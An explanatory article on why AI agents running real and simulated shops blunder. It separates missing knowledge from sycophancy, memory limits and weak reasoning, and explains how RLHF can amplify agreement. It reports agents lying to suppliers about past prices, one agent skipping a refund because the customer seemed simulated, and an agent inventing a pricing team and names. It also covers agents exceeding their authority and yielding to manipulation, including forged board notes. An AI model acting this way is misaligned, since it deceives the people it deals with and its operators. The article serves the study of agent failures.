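# Why AI agents blunder: telling missing knowledge apart from eagerness to help, limited memory and weak reasoning

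## AI agents and the shop experiments that made their mistakes famous

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave in the real world, have put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. The agents found suppliers, set prices and hired people. They also made mistakes that few human shopkeepers would make, and these got most of the publicity.

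One of the first of these mistakes involved cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. In the spring of 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius was running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office when an employee asked it, not very seriously, to stock a cube. Colleagues joined in, and Claudius began stocking what it called "specialty metal items". According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial, the agent quoted prices without doing any research and sold cubes for less than it had paid. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the trial.

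At least four explanations fit. Claudius may not have known what a tungsten cube costs. It may have known, or had an easy way to find out, but given in to its customers because training had made it agreeable. The purchase price may have been in an old message that was no longer available to the model. Or the agent may have had every figure it needed and failed to put them together. The sale would look the same to the customer in all four cases. Anthropic's own guesses included Claude's training as a helpful assistant, trouble with learning and memory, and a lack of good business tools.

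Some people find blunders like this reassuring about the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. They argue that such an AI would also lack facts about the world that it could not work out by thinking alone, so its early plans would fail visibly and people would have time to respond. The loss on the cubes supports this argument only if a missing fact caused it. If the shop assistant lost money because it was eager to please, a misaligned AI might not make the same mistake, since it need not share that eagerness.

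### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model needs other software to act. When its output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run a search or send an email, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next step.

Claudius handled one request well when an employee asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. The software adds such a message to the model's text, and the model responds with a web search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model picks out sellers of Dutch goods (Claudius quickly found two). Further turns of the loop can produce an email to a wholesaler, a reply to the customer, and a new price in the checkout system. None of these steps is difficult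 on its own, but running a shop requires thousands of them to fit together.

The instructions, tools, notes and checks around a model are together called its scaffold. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, send email, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It had to ask Andon Labs to do any physical work, and the company's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

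The notes were there because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The full history of a month's trading would overflow it. Scaffold designers can drop the oldest messages, give the agent a notebook to consult, or use compaction, which replaces older text in the context window with a summary. With any of these methods, the agent may lose something it will need later.

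An agent also brings to the job what its model learned in training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Facts help with prediction, so the model learns a great many of them, such as what tungsten is, how wholesalers work, and that Irn-Bru is a Scottish soft drink. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of response they want. This stage gives the model much of its manner and habits, including how readily it agrees with people, what it refuses, and whether it checks something before answering.

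The division of labour is rough, since post-training can also teach skills. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by a founder of Andon Labs about the company's experiments, gives a possible example. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7 at running a simulated vending business. This puzzled the company until it read Anthropic's documentation for the new model. By Petersson's account, Anthropic had removed a part of post-training meant to develop business skills. That explanation fits the timing, but nobody has tested it by putting the missing part back.

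An agent cannot learn from either stage of training what is in the storeroom this morning or what a particular customer agreed to last week. In these experiments, the model also did not continue training while it worked, so the agent kept what it learned on the job only as long as that information stayed in its context window or notes.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's office shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. In phase one, which lasted about a month, the agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the vending business. The agent gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15,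 the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius also did some things well that month. It found suppliers for unusual goods and reordered stock when it ran low. It took up an employee's suggestion of pre-orders and announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees tried from the start to make it misbehave, but it refused their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

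For phase two, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt much of the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), Claudius received a customer database, a proper web browser, a reminder tool, a way to collect payment before placing an order, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added two more agents. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, and Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls with the company's branding.

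The business recovered as the phase went on, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Even some kinds of tungsten cube made a profit, helped by a laser engraver that Andon Labs bought to do the lettering itself. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to the compulsory checks, which raised prices and lengthened the promised waits but made both more realistic. It thought the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, Seymour Cash.

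The recovery is good evidence that the early failures could be fixed, but much weaker evidence about what caused each one. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and division of work in overlapping steps, and during the same months its employees grew tired of haggling. People still had to stock the shelves and rescue the agents from bad deals, and Anthropic said the gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one was still wide.

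Petersson recalled that Andon Labs' vending machines worked poorly at first, became workable about six months later, and eventually seemed too easy, so the company looked for something harder.

### A store in San Francisco

In San Francisco the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in Union Street and handed it to an agent named Luna, telling it to do whatever it wanted there. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reported when the shop opened in April 2026 that Luna had designed it, posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna also picked the two employees and chose the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, written that same month, reported that Luna had spent about $13,000 so far and that the shop felt more or less normal.

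Andon Labs kept one safeguard by employing the two workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Luna still has real authority over them. In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

The most detailed accounts come from Petersson's talk and cover 4 March to 22 June 2026, when Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8. The store made 512 sales and took in $17,194, or about $34 a sale. Its bank balance fell from roughly $100,000 to $66,612. Rent caused the largest single drop, and no choice of model would have avoided it. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Luna's tokens cost $15,744, or 92 cents for every dollar of revenue, before rent, wages or the cost of the goods.

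In mid-September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the store was still losing money but that its staff were content.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent named Mona that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas made the coffee and took their instructions over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Mona's own brief instructions as running a profitable café, being friendly and easygoing, and working out the practical details by itself.

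With a page of instructions and some human help, the AI agent Mona got through the dozens of small, interdependent steps involved in opening a café in a regulated city. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, and secured a permit for outdoor seating. Business Today (2026) adds that it sourced the coffee beans, set the menu prices and applied for the food permits. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities, according to Fortune.

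Daily trading went worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of the café's most famous purchase, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the odder deliveries. Mona ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that sandwiches came off the menu.

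In May The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported sales of a little over $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so those figures make the trading look worse than it was. Petersson's figures, which exclude fixed costs, still show a loss of nearly $6,000 by early June, when Mona had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in about $9,000.

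Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The cumulative loss shrank slightly over the following weeks, and the new model proved harder to fool. Petersson warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Gemini had run the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage brought in curious visitors and unusual demand, while GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business. No one ran a matching café under a human manager, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss came from the agent rather than the location, the season or the competition.

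The latest results are from November 2026, when Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs describes its café as a controlled environment for bringing out the ways agents fail and says it was never a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An experiment with that purpose will produce more good stories about failure than a fair sample of an agent's working days would.

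### The simulated vending machines

Andon Labs can run a real café only once, so it uses simulation for repeated trials. Its work on AI businesses also began with simulation. In 2024, when most tests consisted of single questions, Petersson and his co-founder wanted to know whether a model could stay coherent over a very long task. Having it run a whole company seemed too ambitious, so they built Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. Project Vend was an attempt to repeat the test with a real fridge.

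The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, takes some of its difficulties from the real machines. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it misses that fee for more than ten days in a row. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the only score is the final bank balance.

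In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench table with an average of $15,515. Later that month Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, and running it for a simulated year cost $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra. Grok 4.7 reached $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had finished with $35, less than a tenth of its starting money.

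The best score has risen by about $820 a month, according to Andon Labs' fitted line, but newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the earlier Opus 5.

Three newer models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, lied to suppliers to get better prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were what its previous distributor had charged. This is very different from giving tungsten away, but an agent may treat people differently when it suspects they are simulated. Petersson showed an example of Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of the simulation.

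These scores could be much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that.

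## What it means for an agent to lack a fact

Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and a missing fact was one of four possible explanations. This explanation is easy to accept too quickly, because a critic can blame almost any mistake on missing knowledge. Strictly, a knowledge gap caused a failure only if the agent needed a fact, did not have it, and could not have worked it out from the information it had.

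An agent needed a fact only if knowing it would have changed what the agent did. The agent lacked the fact if it was in neither the model's training data nor the text and notes available to the agent. If the fact was once in the agent's context window but had since dropped out, the cause is limited memory. The agent's tools also count as part of what it had, so an agent with a web browser has a way to reach most published facts.

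Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, put a number on how much an agent needs a fact. They gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and hid a few facts in each. They measured the value of a hidden fact by its regret, which is the loss that the safest plan can still suffer while the planner does not know whether the fact holds:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

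The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that cannot work has a loss of 1. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

In one task, two vehicles give people rides from door to door. The records show that vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today its real deadline is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. Vehicle 2's unrecorded deadline of 10:40 has a regret of zero, though it sounds just as important, because the same plan is best with or without it. A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. For an agent that has all the other hidden facts, the deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of only 0.007.

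An agent does not always need bad news to make the best choice. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but does not change the best recipe.

### Five ways to be without a fact

An agent can fail to use a needed fact for at least five reasons, only some of which are knowledge gaps in the strict sense.

| Situation | Example from running a café | Knowledge gap in the strict sense? |
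|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | A food safety rule introduced after its training ended | Only if the agent could not look it up |
| The model learned the fact but did not bring it to mind | Whole eggs can burst when an oven heats them fast | No |
| The fact is local, and the agent could have looked it up or asked | Whether the kitchen has a stove | No, if the agent had reason to ask |
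| The fact is local, and only a trial would reveal it | How many customers would come at 7 a.m. | Yes |
| The fact depends on someone's word, which the agent cannot check | Whether somebody really promised a customer a discount | Yes, but the agent can still decide how far to trust the claim |

A local fact is about one particular place, person or time, so it is unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Unused knowledge is a fact that the model can state when asked but did not use when it acted.

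Under a broader definition, an agent lacked a fact if telling it the fact beforehand would have prevented the mistake, so all five situations would count as knowledge gaps. This definition is easier to test than the strict one, and it works well if the goal is only to predict whether a plan will fail, whatever the reason the facts are missing. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 58% to 98% of the agents' first plans were unworkable when they had to ask for the hidden facts, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

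The weakness of the broad definition is that telling an agent a fact may only remind it of something it already knows. A model that can explain why eggs burst may still act better if somebody mentions it first, and it seems wrong to call that ignorance. The definition also includes both mistakes that a more capable agent would avoid and mistakes that it could not. Better reasoning might lead an agent to remember a law or ask about a stove, but it would not reveal how many people want coffee at seven in the morning.

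The choice of definition matters for the argument that a misaligned AI would fail early. That argument relies on facts that an AI cannot work out by thinking alone, so a mistake supports it only if the AI lacked a fact under the narrow definition.

### The onion contract and the guard's wage

During phase two of Project Vend, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price had risen, the shop would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which, according to Anthropic, bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

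The model would probably have named the law if asked, though Anthropic did not report trying this. The act is old and public, and people like to cite it as a curiosity, so it probably appears many times in the text that models learn from.

Large models also store far more facts than they readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and having it supply the missing piece. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four differently worded questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the passage and two in reverse. The model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. It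 had to pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact, but a single success with the passage was enough to count as storing it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

The reverse questions are the most relevant to the onion case. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club. The question "What does the Onion Futures Act ban?" names the law, whereas Cash had to get from a friendly business proposal to a law that nobody had mentioned. Calderon and colleagues did not test Claude, and a shop request is different from a quiz question, but their results make it plausible that the model had stored the law and did not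 recall it.

A researcher could test this on the version of Claude that ran the shop, with web search turned off, by asking questions that give away less and less:

- What does the Onion Futures Act prohibit?
- Are there any goods that US law does not allow people to trade as futures?
- A colleague wants to fix a price now for onions in January. Is there any problem with that?

Testers should ask each question in several wordings and collect several answers to each, because one answer may be luck. If the model could describe the act but saw no problem with the colleague's request, it failed to use knowledge it had in the onion contract case. If it could not describe the act even when given the name, it probably never learned about the act.

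Failing such a test would still make it only probable that the model lacks the fact, because a model can fail despite having it. In an extreme case, *Inside-Out* (2025) found models that never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though they ranked it above every wrong candidate. One way to catch some of these cases is to supply the first token of the answer and see whether the model can finish it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) does this and compares the correct start with equally likely wrong starts, so that the hint alone cannot explain a success.

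Passing a test can mislead too. A question that mentions onion futures supplies the connection that the agent missed in the shop. And if the model reasons before it answers, it may have deduced or guessed the fact instead of remembering it, so Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off when they tested for stored facts. A correct answer to a direct question shows at most that the model has the fact, not that it would recall it in the middle of a negotiation.

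It is also doubtful that the contract broke the law. The act, as given in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), covers onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an organised exchange. An office shop is not an exchange, and under Cash's terms it would not have delivered any onions. Other financial rules might still have applied. The agents gave up the plan because an employee told them it was illegal, although Claudius had a browser and could have looked up the statute.

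The wage Claudius offered a security officer is a simpler case. After an employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked that employee to take the job at $10 an hour, which Anthropic described as substantially below California's minimum wage. The exact minimum changes, but it has been above $10 for years, so even outdated knowledge would have been enough to recognize that the offer was too low, and a quick search would have shown it. Claudius probably had the knowledge and failed to use it here too, although again nobody has published the model's answer to a direct question.

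Claudius had no authority to hire anyone either. That was a local fact about its job, and it could have asked Anthropic before it started negotiating. It also proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, without knowing who they were. A missing fact does not explain this plan, because Claudius could have noticed that it had nobody to write to.

### The eggs, and why "it should have asked" is about judgment

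Mona's order of 120 eggs for the café in Stockholm involved a local fact, which was that the café had no stove. But any of the baristas could have told Mona this on Slack.

When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to an account Willison quotes. By then Mona knew about the stove, but it failed to use common kitchen knowledge that the model very likely had. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, and it is hard to name any fact it lacked there.

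People naturally respond to the egg order by saying that Mona should have asked whether the café had a stove. If a short message would have settled that, the missing fact does not fully explain the order, because we also need to explain why Mona didn't ask. Perhaps the agent did not notice that it was assuming a stove, or noticed and misjudged the risk. Both are failures of judgment. Telling Mona that the café has no stove would prevent the next order of eggs but not an order of frozen food for a café without a freezer, whereas a habit of checking the equipment first would prevent both.

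Asking interrupts people, so it isn't always worthwhile. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists "asking only when the value of information exceeds interruption cost" among the things current agents cannot do reliably. Asking about the eggs would clearly have been worth the interruption, since a barista could have answered in seconds and the order was large.

Other cases are less clear, and hindsight can easily make criticism unfair. A human manager would have seen the kitchen on the first day and learned about the stove without asking. An agent that works through text cannot see the kitchen, and it cannot ask about everything. Blaming it for not asking is fair only if it could have told beforehand that the fact was both uncertain and important. The cooking equipment clearly meets that standard when the agent is about to order ingredients that need cooking.

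### How often agents ask

Several recent experiments have measured whether agents notice that something is missing. Tests from 2025, such as QuestBench, mostly put the gap in the opening request, where a model could find it by reading carefully. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to see. They added 1,131 obstacles to 300 programming and database tasks, each a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defined how quick a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

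Given all the information at the start, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. The researchers had chosen obstacles that an agent could not get around by searching or guessing, so any agent that failed to ask was bound to do much worse. How seldom the agents asked the right question is more informative than the drop in their scores. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked the right question for 14% of the obstacles and Claude Opus 4.6 for 61%.

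Many of the gaps came to light only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the task description without access to the database, the share of obstacles it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore cannot ask all its questions before it starts work. The team also trained a smaller model with rewards for asking well-aimed questions. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming. This supports treating a failure to ask as a problem of judgment, since the training taught the model when to ask and did not supply the missing facts.

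Agents are especially bad at noticing a missing rule. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 fully specified tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint (such as a ban on reading secret files). They tested five models in four scaffolds, over 20,160 runs. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing and only 4.9% when a constraint was missing.

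Agents without the constraint finished the task in about 77% of runs, as often as agents with full instructions, but broke the missing rule every time they finished. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while an agent that is missing a rule can carry on without any trouble. This helps explain the onion contract and the guard's wage in the shop, since nothing in either negotiation would have stopped Claudius from completing the deal.

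The scaffold made a large difference to how often agents asked. With one of the four scaffolds, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. So when an agent fails to ask, the model may be only part of the reason.

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the facts that matter. Tang and colleagues paired many of their important hidden facts with unimportant ones of the same form, such as the deadlines for the two vehicles. An agent that worked out what its plan depended on should have learned mostly the important facts. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of their unimportant counterparts. On the larger problems, this small preference disappeared. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions per task on most of those problems and still learned only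 37% of the important facts.

The same models could usually plan well once they had the facts. On a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an unworkable one, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.60 when it had to ask for the facts and 0.03 when it already had them. This experiment dates from November 2026, so newer models than the ones Trinh and colleagues tested in the spring still have the problem.

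These tests are harder than real work in one way and easier in another. The simulated colleagues answered only specific questions, so an agent that asked "Are there any other constraints?" learned nothing. A real barista would probably have had a lot to say if Mona had asked what it should know about the kitchen. But real people can also be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the person with the hidden facts, and after a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated person. An agent that waits for people to correct its mistakes may therefore learn that something is wrong without learning what it is.

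### The café's opening hours

After GPT-5.5 took over the café, Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. The café had never been open outside those hours, as Petersson pointed out, but the agent analysed the sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café had made no sales at other times.

This answer has two separate faults. One is a missing observation, since nobody knew how many customers would come at other times. This is a knowledge gap even on the narrow definition. The agent could have made a better guess by asking regular customers or looking at the hours of nearby cafés, but only opening at those times would have shown the real demand.

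The other fault is the inference. A closed café makes no sales whether a hundred people want to come in or none do, so zero sales are not evidence of either high or low demand. The agent could have worked this out from the opening hours and sales records it already had.

The two faults also need different remedies. Telling the agent how many people would come at seven would have improved its answer but not its reasoning. With sound reasoning, the agent would still have lacked the number, but it would have known that it did. It could then have said so and suggested opening an hour earlier for two weeks and counting the customers. Such a trial is cheap and easy to reverse, so the longer an agent goes without trying it, the more its ignorance also reflects poor judgment.

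### Taking someone's word for it

Sometimes the only source for a fact is a person who may be lying. When Anthropic's staff were voting on a name for the agent that became Seymour Cash, one employee told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business. In Stockholm, a customer wrote to Mona, then running on Gemini, saying they had been given a 99% discount and asking how to use it. Mona told them to mention it to the barista at the till.

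In both cases the agent lacked a fact because it did not know whether the claim was true. But it had enough information to recognize that the claim was unconfirmed. Claudius could have asked the voters, and Mona could have asked the customer to say who had promised the discount, or checked with the staff.

An agent that cannot check a claim can still compare the consequences of being wrong, as Tang and colleagues' measure of regret does. If the customer was lying, honouring the discount would give away almost the whole price. If the customer was telling the truth, charging the full price until somebody confirmed the discount would cause a short delay and perhaps a refund. Waiting was clearly safer, so the missing fact does not explain why Mona said yes.

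## Mistakes that come from training to be helpful

Mona wrote "Great, a discount!" to the customer who claimed 99% off, in an email that Petersson showed in his talk. Anthropic and Andon Labs have both suggested that replies like this come from training language models to be helpful assistants. An assistant that usually gives people what they ask for may keep doing so when it is supposed to be making a profit.

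A helpfulness disposition is a trained tendency to agree, concede and comply, even when this harms the assigned goal. Researchers have mostly studied one part of it, sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the task.

### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Much of post-training relies on comparing responses. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the best one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in a way that predicts the raters' choices. They then adjust the first model to produce responses that score highly. When the raters are people, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

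The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y and y′ are two responses to it, and r is the score. Raters should split evenly between two responses with equal scores. If they choose one response 60% of the time, its score must be about 0.41 higher than the other's.

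The last step has a standard objective, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to work out when agreement grows:

choose π to maximise: E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy, π, is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities for every response it could give to x. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the responses π produces. The model before this step is π₀, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π₀. It is zero if they have not moved. A larger β increases the pressure to score well by reducing the penalty for moving away from π₀.

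Nothing in this objective mentions agreement. A preference for it enters earlier, when raters choose between a response that goes along with the user and one that corrects the user. The reward model learns that preference as part of r, and the last step then strengthens it, because the best policy under the objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response becomes more or less likely according to its score, and β multiplies the effect.

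In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time before this training. Raters have a fairly mild preference for agreement, choosing it 60% of the time, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.6, so the model agrees 76% of the time. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 times to begin with, the same training would raise that to fewer than 8 in 1,000. The effect is strong when the model already gives both responses fairly often. Requests for a discount are probably such a case, because they have no factually correct answer.

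Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Neither reason favours one side of a debate, so a model trained on such choices can learn to agree with people who hold opposite views. Whether it learns to agree also depends on the size of the raters' preferences, because agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average if its few losses are much larger than its wins.

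Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, sometimes put as tentatively as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then had the reward models score them. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an assistant model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

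Training on ratings therefore pushes towards agreement in a large minority of cases and towards accuracy in the rest. However, the experiment used questions with known answers and did not test anyone running a shop. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and that training can then amplify them, and it applies this idea to changes in the raters' state.

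Developers can subtract a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, though they did not train a model with it. This method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and polite vagueness is hard to tell from mild agreement. Replacing human raters with a model removes the human wish for support but may introduce other faults. Rewarding checkable results, such as a program that passes its tests, leaves less room for flattery.

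The shop adds a difficulty that is rare in chat. The person asking a chatbot for help is usually also the person it is meant to serve, so pleasing them is much the same as serving them. Claudius was meant to serve the shop, but its requests came from customers who wanted to pay less. A habit of pleasing whoever asks, which worked well in training, would lose the shop money.

### Four tendencies that look alike

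People call an agent "too helpful" for at least four different behaviors: giving in to a request, accepting a claim without evidence, doing more than anyone asked, and dropping a decision it has made. The ratings account explains some of these better than others.

In phase one of Project Vend, customers persuaded Claudius over Slack to give them numerous discount codes. It then let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Most of these customers only had to ask and had no need to deceive it, as one would expect if training had rewarded going along with people.

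Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a more expensive case. The company then had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, run by agents on six different models and used by more than 500 people. One agent, on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" selling $50 of credit for $1. A customer offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent at first misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When the customer asked it to do the sums properly, it replied "You're absolutely right!" and raised the credit to $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought.

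The agent had the facts it needed in this exchange, because it stated both figures itself. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent put the cost of the goods at about $493,345 and the revenue at $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. It could do the calculation when a question prompted it to. Eagerness to please and poor reasoning are both possible reasons it had not done so earlier, and Andon Labs blames both.

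**Accepting claims without evidence.** The employee who told Claudius about the supposed vote for "Big Dawg" wanted to be believed rather than granted a favour. The announcement that Mihir was now the actual chief executive involved a further mistake, because Claudius confused choosing a name for an agent with choosing a person for the job. Anthropic's staff had to take the post back and give it to Seymour Cash. A wish to please may explain why Claudius accepted the vote count, but misunderstanding what the vote was for looks more like bad reasoning.

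The Wall Street Journal's newsroom later tried both approaches on Claudius. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", an appeal that contained no claim anyone could check. The second time, they produced forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

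Some agents did more than anyone asked. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a guard. Another of Andon Labs' agents set up a board of directors for itself and made a trusted customer its chairman. A customer with an imaginary budget of $1 million asked a third agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped the email.

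Agents also invented things to avoid disappointing people. When a co-founder of Andon Labs asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team with four roles. When he asked for their names, the agent noted in its written reasoning that it had no names and should not make up real ones, but then it supplied four. Andon Labs says that in practically every example of deception it had found, an agent made something up to please a customer.

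Ratings could also explain this behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies to any trait that tends to come with a high score, which would include enthusiasm or visible effort if raters liked those. But they measured only agreement, and an email to MIT may equally come from a poor understanding of what a vending business is for.

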